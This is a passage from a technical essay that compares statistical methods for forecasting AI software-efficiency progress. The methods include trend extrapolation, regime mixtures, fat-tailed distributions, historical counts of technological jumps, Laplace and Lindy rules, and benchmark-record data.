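The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. With five years of data, the two terms are 3 and 1.8 at a three-year horizon but 10 and 20 at a ten-year horizon, so error in the drift matters more than future shocks in long forecasts. K is also unknown, and dividing the forecast error by its estimated size gives a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, the same result derived above in a different setting.

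Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the price histories of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. At each past date, they estimated the trend from the five previous yearly changes, then compared their forecasts with the prices that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts in all, at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. After rescaling, errors from very different technologies fell close to a single Student-t curve.

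However, real squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version predicted, because yearly changes are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. Once Farmer and Lafond added this correlation, choosing its strength to match the size of the errors, the shape of the error distribution passed their statistical tests (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21). The tests very strongly rejected the model without correlation. Forecasts that give each year an independent growth rate are therefore too narrow for ordinary technologies, and probably for AI too.

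These results support fat-tailed forecasts only when the record is short. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of fat tails in the yearly shocks themselves. In their simulations, fat-tailed shocks enlarged forecast errors mostly at short horizons and had a small effect at longer ones. They used a Student-t distribution only because K is estimated from little data, and it becomes almost normal with 30 or more years of history. For solar panels, with 33 yearly changes, they used a normal distribution and estimated a 5% chance that prices would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

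The data also contain breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these, but the forecast errors include their effects and still fit the curve, so Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is the best evidence for plain trend extrapolation, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Most of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals, and the sample excludes 13 of the original 66 technologies because their full history showed no clear improvement. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which trends would stall, so the sample probably understates the chance of progress arriving much later than forecast. Even in this sample, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

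Their data also suggest a rough figure for the baseline. Technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. Extended to a growth rate of 1.10 a year, the curves give K = 0.54 and K = 0.86. With five years of data and uncorrelated shocks, the chance of a thousandfold gain within three years is 2% or 6%, and correlated shocks would raise both figures. These figures extrapolate beyond the sample, which contains almost nothing like AI and whose fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. Even so, an error model fitted to ordinary cost data, with no term for breakthroughs, gives several times the baseline's 0.7%.

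*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the method above, which uses only time, with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors have the same sign and a similar size, so using production instead of time would seldom have made the forecasts much more accurate.

### A few named regimes

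A Student-t gives no reason for a fast or slow decade. A mixture of regimes does: the forecaster lists a few possible worlds, makes a forecast for each and averages the results,

P(T ≤ t) = w₁P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂P₂(T ≤ t) + w₃P₃(T ≤ t)

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the old trend continues, a 10% chance that the median growth rate doubles to 9× a year, and a 10% chance that it halves to 1.7×. Each regime keeps the baseline's spread of 0.3 around its own median.

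If the trend continues, the three-year chance is still 0.7%, which contributes 0.5 percentage points after weighting. In the doubled regime it is 44%, which contributes 4.4 points. The halved regime contributes nothing, so the total is 5%. The chance of waiting more than ten years is 13%, with 7.8 points from the halved regime and 4.9 from the continued trend.

Each percentage point of weight moved from the old trend to the doubled regime adds 0.43 points to the three-year chance. Weights of 90/5/5 give 3%, and weights of 60/20/20 give 9%. Tripling the growth rate in the fast regime instead of doubling it would also give 9%. A 5% early tail from this model mostly reflects the 10% weight the forecaster gave the fast regime, so the argument has to be about whether that weight is reasonable.

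People who build such mixtures usually have specific mechanisms in mind. The obvious mechanism for the fast regime is the feedback loop in which AI does more of the AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which this loop gradually raises the growth rate from what human researchers can sustain to a much higher, machine-speed rate, until physical or other limits make progress level off. A sudden doubling of g only crudely approximates this gradual rise.

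A shortage of computing power could cause the slow regime. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving compute growth would then halve software progress. They apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and measure the effect with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They project that an AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a month will arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. The delay is seven years for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time.

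That forecast's model assumes that only compute limits research, which rules out the fast regime just described. When Whitfill and colleagues also include human researchers, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, provided that the workforce keeps growing at its recent pace. They don't consider a large workforce of AI researchers. It is sensible to combine the two models in a mixture, since each leaves out the main mechanism in the other.

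Others expect a slowdown because of the shape of the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons and finds that they match the data better than an exponential, although the S-shaped model has more parameters. It places the turning point for base models just after September 2024 and projects that reasoning ability will level off soon. In November 2026, forecasters calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau that close. This slow regime therefore deserves less weight than it did in February, but a compute shortage after 2028 is still possible.

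### A yearly chance of a new slope

Each run draws its regime from the 80/10/10 mixture at the start, as if any change had already happened unnoticed. The slope could also change later. Economists have a standard tool for this from *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989), which models an economy's average growth rate as occasionally jumping between a few values, with a fixed probability of a switch in each period. Economists can't observe the regime directly, so they infer it from the growth figures.

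In a later survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, Hamilton (2016) reports that US output grows at an average of 4.5% a year in expansions, and that an expansion in one quarter continues into the next 95% of the time. He also describes the view that a recession is just an unlucky run of ordinary shocks, which economists label as if it were a different state. The same doubt applies to AI, where two good years could reflect either a new regime or a lucky run of ordinary shocks.

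Unlike a recession, a change in how people do AI research might be permanent. We can add a permanent change to the baseline by assuming that each year there is a 10% chance (strictly, a rate of 0.1) that the slope changes, at most once, and that it is equally likely to double or halve. By year three, 26% of runs have changed slope, and half of those, or 13% of all runs, have become faster. That is more than the 10% in the fixed mixture, but a typical fast run has spent only about half of the three years at the new speed, so the chance of reaching the milestone within three years is only 3%. By year ten the effect has had time to build up, and 15% of runs have still not reached the milestone.

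The doubling and halving are guesses. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, object to models in which the series can only return to a fixed list of regimes. They instead draw the slope after each break from a general distribution, which they estimate from the slopes between past breaks. Their forecasts of US Treasury bill rates were more accurate than those from methods that ignored future breaks, particularly at long horizons. In their model, the longer the current regime has lasted, the lower the estimated chance of a break in the next period.

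This is probably the right structure for AI, but there is much less data to estimate it with, because software efficiency has a short history with few candidate breaks, while interest rates have a long history with several. An AI forecaster who copied the method would have to choose most of the distribution of new slopes by judgement, and that judgement would determine the tails, just as the 80/10/10 weights do.

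### What new data do to the weights

The weights on regimes should change as evidence arrives. By Bayes's rule, each regime's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability density of the observed data under that regime. Suppose the three slopes are exactly 9×, 3× and 1.7× a year, and each year's measured log growth differs from its true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Starting from 80/10/10, one year of data gives the following weights.

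| Measured gain in the next year | Old trend (3×) | Doubled (9×) | Halved (1.7×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 81% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 3× | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 5× | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 9× | 42% | 58% | 0.3% |

One ordinary year of 3× growth reduces the probability of the fast regime almost to zero, and one year of 9× growth raises it above one half. A year of 5× growth leaves the probability nearly unchanged because 5× is about halfway between the two regimes' slopes on a log scale, even though people would probably call such a year an acceleration.

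The slow regime is much harder to confirm or dismiss than the fast one. Halving the slope changes yearly log growth by 0.55, compared with 1.10 for doubling it, so the same measurement error can more easily hide a slowdown. The slow regime's weight would rise above 50% only after four consecutive years of 1.7× growth. Early tails based on a faster regime should therefore grow or shrink quickly as data come in, while late tails based on a slower one should persist.

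Real updating is slower for two reasons. If the slope can change every year, the forecaster has to move some weight from the old trend back to the other regimes before each new observation, so the fast regime always keeps some probability. A 9× year could also be an ordinary 3× year plus a threefold jump rather than a faster trend, and the forecaster needs the next year's data to tell which.

The Student-t is also a mixture, with infinitely many components. The integral that produced it averages normal curves that have the same median growth rate but different variances. With ν = 3 and s = 0.3, the middle 80% of those curves have standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.68. Narrow curves contribute most of the probability near the centre of the distribution, and the rare wide ones contribute nearly all of it in the tails. The regimes in the previous example have the same width but different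 centres, so they can represent a specific story about faster or slower progress, which the Student-t can't.

A forecaster who uses a fat-tailed distribution should also update its hidden weights on curves of different widths. After seeing a growth rate of twice the median, which is 2.3 scale units above it, the forecaster should shift weight towards the wider curves and roughly double the estimated variance. The forecaster then expects larger surprises in both directions, including unusually slow growth. In a mixture of regimes, the same observation would make slow growth less likely.

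### Every method on the same example

| Method | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Median | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth baseline | about 0 | 0.7% | 6.3 years | 6% |
| Jumps with compensation | 0.5% | 5% | 6.5 years | 14% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.3 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 6.3 years | 11% |
| Fixed regimes, weighted 80/10/10 | about 0 | 5% | 6.3 years | 13% |
| One change of slope, at a rate of 0.1 a year | about 0 | 3% | 6.2 years | 15% |

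The medians are nearly identical, so a forecaster who published only those would hide the differences between the methods. The jump, Student-t and fixed-regime models agree to within about a percentage point on the chance of arrival within three years. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because different but equally defensible inputs would have separated the results. Arrival within three years needs 2.1 times the median growth, and with the inputs used here, each model gives a chance of around one in ten to something of about that size. The regime model puts 10% on a doubled slope, the jump model gives a 26% chance of at least one 30× advance (which is often not quite enough), and the Student-t model gives about 5% to growth at more than twice the median rate.

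At one year the required growth is 6.3 times the median, and the probability of reaching the milestone now depends on the form of the model. The doubled regime is so slow that, even with its own spread, it reaches the milestone within a year in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. In the jump model, two 30× breakthroughs in the same year are almost enough on their own, and the chance of two or more is 0.5%. The Student-t gives a similar figure, but from runs in its tail where efficiency grows a thousandfold every year.

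Those runs are hard to take seriously as predictions. The same distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 2,800 that AI reaches the milestone within a month, which would need a thousandfold gain in software efficiency in that time. That number comes from the formula for the curve, which has no upper limit on growth, and no mechanism justifies it. A modeller who uses a Student-t should probably cut it off at some maximum rate, but the one-year probability will then depend mostly on the cutoff.

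The methods also differ in their forecasts beyond the first milestone. Suppose a later milestone needs a millionfold gain, twice as far on a log scale. Under the Student-t and the fixed regimes, the chance of reaching it within six years is the same as the chance of reaching the first milestone within three, 4.5% and 5% respectively, because a fast run stays fast. In the jump model the chance drops to 3%, because a run needs about three breakthroughs to get there, and good and bad luck tend to average out over the longer period. The choice of method therefore matters more for takeoff forecasts, which measure the gap between two milestones, than the three-year column suggests.

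### How wide the measured uncertainty already is

The baseline's spread of 0.3 is an invented figure, and estimates of the real growth rate are less certain. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out how fast algorithms must have improved to explain the growth in METR's time horizons. They estimate that time horizon rises as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon. Software progress is then whatever growth in effective compute is left after subtracting physical compute:

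software growth = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of training compute

The result is a log rate of 1.27 a year, or about 3.5×, close to the baseline's 3×. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 3.61, or from 1.9× to 37× a year.

The interval reaches much further above the estimate than below it, and dividing by the estimated exponent, 0.454, is a likely reason. Horizons that double every seven months have a log growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62. If the true exponent were a third lower, the result would rise by 1.31, but if it were a third higher, the result would fall by only 0.65. Small exponents therefore produce very fast growth, just as growth rates near zero produced very long waits.

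The exponent comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying it elsewhere. The time horizons are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) proposes new estimates for individual models because a different statistical curve fits their successes and failures better, so the horizons depend partly on which curve is used. The interval is still useful, but it describes error in measuring a past average, and the future rate could also differ from that average.

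We can apply this uncertainty to the baseline by keeping the median at 3× and widening the spread to match the upper side of the interval. Going from 1.27 to 3.61 is an increase by a factor of 2.86, whose logarithm is 1.05. The end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard deviations from the center, so the log standard deviation is 0.54. Arrival within three years is now 1.38 standard deviations from the median, which gives it a probability of 8%. This is higher than any other figure in the three-year column, even though the trend is smooth and includes no breakthrough term.

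The chance of a long wait depends on how one treats the shorter lower side of the interval. With a spread of 0.54 in both directions, the chance of waiting more than ten years is 19%. If the slow half of the distribution instead uses the spread implied by the lower side, 0.33, the chance is 8%. Also using the estimated median of 1.27 would raise the three-year chance to 13%. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, the median wait would be three years, a larger change than any breakthrough term in the table produces.

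Breakthroughs also add less when the growth-rate distribution is already wide. With a spread of 0.3, compensated jumps raise the three-year chance from 0.7% to 5%. With a spread of 0.54, the same jumps raise it only from 8% to 10%, and the chance of waiting more than ten years stays at 19%.

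## How often technologies have jumped: historical counts

The jump model assumed one 30× breakthrough a decade. Nobody has measured that rate directly for AI software, but researchers have counted how often other technologies jumped. Their totals depend heavily on how they defined a jump.

### The AI Impacts investigation

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering a bounty. It then gathered historical data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, book production and chess programs.

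AI Impacts measured the size of a jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if the record was 600 units five years ago, the trend was two units a year and a new invention reaches 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts recalculated the trend at each data point and called a jump large if its size was at least 100 years. A new point often looks surprising when the earlier data are sparse or noisy, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke an established trend.

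The search found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these large, robust jumps. The average trend had about one per thousand years.

AI Impacts describes the results as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain them. The 32% is therefore probably too high for an ordinary technology. The yearly rate is harder to interpret, because some trends cover thousands of years before organised research existed. For example, the height of the tallest structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Long, slow periods like this lower the average, so a modern research field could have a rate well above one per thousand years.

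*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also shows that the ten events differ a lot in size. Nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful per unit of weight as earlier explosives, and the first intercontinental missile crossed the Atlantic about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft in the data. But the first non-stop transatlantic flight was only about four times as fast as the best ships, and the superconductor on the list raised the record temperature about threefold. Both of these smaller jumps still equaled a century or more of progress at the previous rate, because earlier progress had been so slow.

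### How the choice of metric changes the count

An invention can be a jump on one measure and ordinary progress on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of an explosion of a given size.

The number and size of jumps also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876 relative to linear or exponential growth, but never by more than ten years relative to a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it is vertical. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship of the same period, was about 400 years ahead of the first kind of trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola. The forecaster Nuño Sempere encountered the same problem in *Discontinuous Progress*, where two estimates of a single jump in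 1931 were 11 and 40.5 years. A forecaster who already projects superexponential growth in AI should therefore add fewer jumps than one who projects a constant rate.

Some jumps happen because a smooth trend crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. Grace notes that by the time their range was long enough, they were already much faster than ships. Anyone tracking speed and range separately could have predicted this jump.

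Critics of these counts object that almost any change looks continuous, even the Industrial Revolution, if a historian searches long enough for the right variable. They think it matters more whether the change was too fast for governments and companies to react. This is a fair point about the effects of AI, but it matters less for the baseline example, where the model fixes software efficiency as the metric in advance. It applies more to milestones such as replacing a company's programmers, which may be reached suddenly, as crossing the Atlantic was.

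The type of metric also seems to matter. In the AI Impacts data, 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends closer to a product's main purpose had only two jumps, neither large. Software efficiency is probably more like the second group, since getting more capability from each unit of compute is much of what AI developers want. However, six trends is a very small sample.

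These jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. Grace found sharp changes of this kind in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. That favours models in which a breakthrough also changes the growth rate. The advances in electronic components that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied look more like single steps. In three-year periods that began with a substantial advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. Some of this is a selection effect, because every period started with an unusually good year.

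### Sempere's count of 50 technologies

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. After reading briefly about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 (24%) had "big" discontinuities. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass the stricter AI Impacts test, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

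This sample is more representative, but its coding is more subjective. Sempere admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Sempere and AI Impacts both examined eight of the same technologies. Sempere rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts, which collected data on them, found jumps in only three. That suggests Sempere's looser figure is too high, but eight cases are too few to show by how much.

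To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured the time from the earliest mention of each technology to its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which again gives a rate of about 0.1% a year. Sempere then left out printing and counted from 1750, or later for newer technologies. The average for the remaining 11 technologies fell to 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1% a year.

That 1% applies only to technologies that have a jump at some point. Including the 38 without a big jump, and assuming each went 150 years without one, gives 11 first jumps in about 6,700 technology-years, or less than 0.2% a year. Sempere's general estimate is similar, at 0.1% a year, and comes from multiplying a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump by 1% a year. For AI, Sempere raised those two inputs to 30% and 2%, and attributed the adjustment to forecasting experience rather than a formal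 method.

### Estimating a rate from very few events

A forecaster could also estimate λ from the history of AI alone, which may include two breakthroughs or none. Dividing events by years works poorly with so little data. If no breakthrough has happened yet, it gives a rate of zero, which implies that breakthroughs are impossible.

The traditional solution is Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in N trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at

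(S + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule follows from assuming beforehand that every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data.

Laplace's rule can give different probabilities for the same historical record, depending on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if each year counts as a trial.

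They fix this by treating events as a Poisson process in continuous time, as in the jump model. The usual way to describe uncertainty about λ is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The forecaster can think of a as a number of imaginary events and b as the imaginary years in which they happened. After S real events in T real years, the distribution is still a gamma, with a + S events in b + T years. The expected rate is (a + S)/(b + T), and averaging e^(−λt) over the distribution gives

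P(no event in the next t years) = [(b + T) / (b + T + t)]^(a+S)

Sevilla and Erdil set a and b to zero, which gives a prior proportional to 1/λ. This prior is the same whether time is measured in days or decades. The formula becomes (1 + t/T)^(−S). When S is zero, it gives an event zero probability, so Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary event. For consistency, they recommend adding it whenever the observation period is fixed in advance.

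The choice of prior matters a lot for AI. Suppose a forecaster has counted two 30× breakthroughs in a fixed period of 20 years.

| Prior for λ | Expected λ | Chance of a breakthrough within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No imaginary events | 0.10 | 24% |
| One imaginary event | 0.15 | 34% |
| One imaginary event in 100 years | 0.025 | 7% |
| A tenth of an event in 10 years | 0.07 | 18% |

The last two priors start from Sempere's 1% a year but differ because the first gives that figure the weight of a century of evidence and the second only a decade. The formula doesn't set this weight, so a forecaster has to choose it by judging how similar AI is to other technologies. Even with no imaginary events, the 80% interval for λ runs from 0.03 to 0.19.

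### The Lindy rule

If no event has happened in T years, and the forecaster adds one imaginary event, the distribution of λ is T e^(−λT). The chance of waiting more than another t years is then

P(wait > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

This is often called the Lindy rule, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. The blogger Scott Alexander has applied it to AI breakthroughs. The same formula follows if we assume that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t only if that fraction is below T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

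The next breakthrough has a 50% chance of coming within T years, a 25% chance of coming within T/3 years, and a 25% chance of taking more than 3T years. The table below compares these probabilities with those implied by constant rates, assuming the last breakthrough was ten years ago.

| Share of probability | Lindy rule | Constant rate of 0.1 a year | Constant rate with the same median |
|---|---|---|---|
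| 25% | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 30 years | 13.9 years | 20 years |
| 95% | 190 years | 30 years | 43 years |

The Lindy rule gives a much longer late tail because a long wait makes low values of λ more plausible. The early part of the distribution changes far less. The formula is less objective than it looks because the result depends on which past event the wait is measured from. If the last AI breakthrough was the arrival of reasoning models about two years ago, the chance of another within three years is 3/5, or 60%. If it was the Transformer in 2017, the chance is 3/12, or 25%. A breakthrough last month would imply a 97% chance. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations.

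The records studied by Yin and Wang are some evidence for the Lindy rule. They explain their data with a model in which researchers either refine the best solution or try a completely new one. For fairly short waits, the model predicts exactly the Lindy formula for the ratio of the coming wait to the time since the last record. But the model measures these waits in attempts rather than years.

### Semi-informative priors on AGI

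Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), used this kind of reasoning to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Given that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year.

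Davidson replaced that 50% with a first-year probability, 1/N, based on other ambitious projects. With one imaginary success, the chance of still having no AGI after n years of failure and m further years is

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

This is the Lindy rule with N − 1 years added to the time already spent trying. Davidson's preferred value of 1/300 is like assuming that people had already been trying to build AGI for 299 years in 1956, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considered four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes, to choose 1/300.

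| Reference class | First-year probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

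Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but seem the least like AGI. The first class seems the most relevant but allows a 60-fold range. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 only raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the calculation includes 300 imaginary years, which count for more than a few decades of observed failure.

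Davidson's final estimate, which also uses research effort and compute, was 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI already is, which made some sense as a starting point in 2021 but now leaves out most of the relevant evidence. Today it is more useful for estimating the chance that researchers find a missing idea, because nobody can measure how close they are to finding it.

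### What transfers to AI software

The historical counts have to be converted before they can be used to estimate λ for AI, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress on the previous trend. On a trend of 3× a year, a 30× jump equals only 3.1 years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to have counted it. A ten-year jump would be about 59,000×, and a hundred-year jump is hardly imaginable. Measured by multiplication factor, though, 30× would be larger than most of the ten big historical events.

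It may be better to compare the share of all progress that comes from jumps. In the AI Impacts data, large and robust jumps made up 16% of logarithmic progress on average. In the baseline, 16% of the yearly log growth of 1.10 is 0.18, which is what 30× jumps would contribute at a rate of about 0.05 a year. At the jump model's rate of 0.1 a year, breakthroughs account for 31% of progress, about twice the share in the historical trends, which were chosen because they looked jumpy.

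Research effort also grows much faster in AI than in most fields. Davidson cites growth of about 11% a year in AI papers over the two decades before 2019, compared with 4.3% for the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. If breakthroughs depend on total effort, the Lindy rule should measure the time before and after the last breakthrough in research effort instead of years. With effort growing 11% a year and the last breakthrough ten years ago, the median wait for the next one falls from 10 years to 4.8, and the 75th percentile from 30 years to 10. If effort doubles every two years, the median falls to 2 years and the 75th percentile to 4.

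There is little historical evidence that big jumps become more common in proportion to effort. Seven of the nine robust jump events since 1900 in Grace's data happened by 1960, even though there were far more researchers afterwards. Nine events in selected trends are weak evidence, but in Yin and Wang's model, too, records from completely new solutions increase only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Davidson similarly assumes that each 1% increase in total research has the same chance of success. Under either assumption, steady exponential growth in effort produces a constant yearly rate of jumps, which is higher when effort grows faster. Growth of 11% instead of 4.3% would multiply λ by about 2.5, raising Sempere's 1% a year to 2.5%. The same adjustment raises Davidson's central estimate from 4% to 8%.

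The next table puts the different rates into the baseline example, with 30× jumps and compensation.

| Source of the rate | λ per year | Within 3 years | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth baseline | 0 | 0.7% | 6% |
| AI Impacts' average frequency | 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |
| Sempere, for technologies that jump at some point | 0.01 | 1.6% | 7% |
| Sempere's rate for AI, if AI jumps at all | 0.02 | 2.4% | 7% |
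| Historical share of progress from jumps | 0.05 | 4% | 10% |
| One breakthrough a decade | 0.1 | 5% | 14% |

Taken literally, the yearly frequencies hardly change the forecast. The share of progress gives a much larger effect, and I trust it more because it doesn't depend on how many centuries of little progress the data include. Neither comparison contains much evidence from AI. Grace's data include only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AI progresses so fast that even a very important breakthrough would not have counted as a ten-year jump.

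## How large the jumps in AI have been: benchmark and efficiency measurements

Researchers who study AI itself usually measure how much an advance reduces errors on a benchmark (a standard test) or how much compute it saves. Their results suit the jump model better than the historical counts do, but they vary a lot. Estimates for the transformer alone range from about 3× to more than 350×.

### Records on AI benchmarks

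Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements to the best known result on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021. They started with speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its records form long, clean series. AI benchmarks are harder to study because the longest benchmark series in their data has only 13 improvements.

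They measured each AI record by how much it lowered the log odds of an error, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the error rate. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% lowers the log odds by 0.81, and cutting them from 2% to 1% lowers them by 0.70, so halving the error rate counts about the same for a good system as for a mediocre one. If s is the size of the t-th improvement on benchmark c, their model is

ln s = α_c + β ln t + ε

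The term α_c allows some benchmarks to have larger improvements than others. It is a random effect, meaning that the α values for all benchmarks come from a single normal distribution, so the estimate for a benchmark with few records also uses data from the others. β measures how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. Erdil and Sevilla fitted this model to 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks.

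They estimated β at −0.57, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter as large as the first. They tested the model by predicting the last improvement on each benchmark, which they had left out of the fit. The average error was 17%, compared with 24% for assuming no improvement.

The chance of a breakthrough depends on the spread of ε, which has a standard deviation of about 1 on a natural log scale. A 95% interval for the size of the next improvement is about four standard deviations wide, so its upper end is e⁴, or about 54, times its lower end. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times the recent size are possible but should occur about once in fifty records. As a check, they found that roughly 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4, as expected from a normal distribution.

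They also looked for breaks in trend, but only in the speedrunning data. A few games switched suddenly from slow to fast progress, but none of the 25 series with at least 50 records seemed to have two breaks, so there were too few examples to test a model of them. They tried hidden Markov models, which switch between unobserved regimes as Hamilton's model of the economy does. The fitted models tended to lose their randomness, and a simple regression predicted at least as well. The data were too scarce for this result to count as evidence that AI has no regime changes.

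The timing of records is some evidence for a constant arrival rate. If researchers drew solutions at random from a fixed pool at a steady pace, each wait for a record would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In both the speedrunning and the AI data, the waits were constant or lengthened slowly. Most of these records are small improvements, though, so they provide little evidence about the timing of 30× jumps.

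### From benchmark records to efficiency gains

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, with the log odds of an error falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If so, a record ten times the usual size corresponds to the usual efficiency factor raised to the tenth power, not to a tenfold efficiency gain. The exceptional record would correspond to a gain of 2.6× if an ordinary record corresponds to 1.1×, or 29× if an ordinary record corresponds to 1.4×.

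The estimated rate of large jumps therefore depends on how many records make up a year's progress. Suppose four records a year produce the whole 3× trend in the baseline example, and their sizes vary as much as Erdil and Sevilla found. The typical record is then a gain of about 1.17×, and only one in 500 is a gain of 30× or more, so jumps that large occur about 0.008 times a year. With one record a year, the typical gain is 1.8× and the rate of such jumps rises to 0.06. Both rates are below the jump model's assumed 0.1 a year.

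But progress in this example is still far from smooth. If the four records a year arrive at random, they contribute a variance of 2.9 to log efficiency after three years, not much less than the 3.5 from a 30× jump once a decade. About one record in 60 is more than ten times the typical size, and these account for a seventh of all progress, close to the 16% share that AI Impacts found for large jumps in other technologies. A forecaster who models only large breakthroughs could miss much of the variation, because medium-sized advances also, by chance, add more progress in some periods than in others.

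These figures probably overstate the variation in software efficiency as a whole. A team can set a record by using more compute or a trick that works on only one benchmark, and such differences largely cancel out across many benchmarks. The data also end before general-purpose language models replaced most specialised systems.

### The transformer in a smooth trend

Efficiency studies measure compute savings directly. Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well they predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a text collection. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×).

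Ho and colleagues measured the transformer's effect by adding a term to their model that reduces a transformer's loss, a measure of prediction error, by a fixed percentage. Their best estimate was 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, an older design would need an estimated 7.2 times the compute (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×) to make up the difference. They attribute about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years (on a log scale) to the transformer, or nearly two years of progress.

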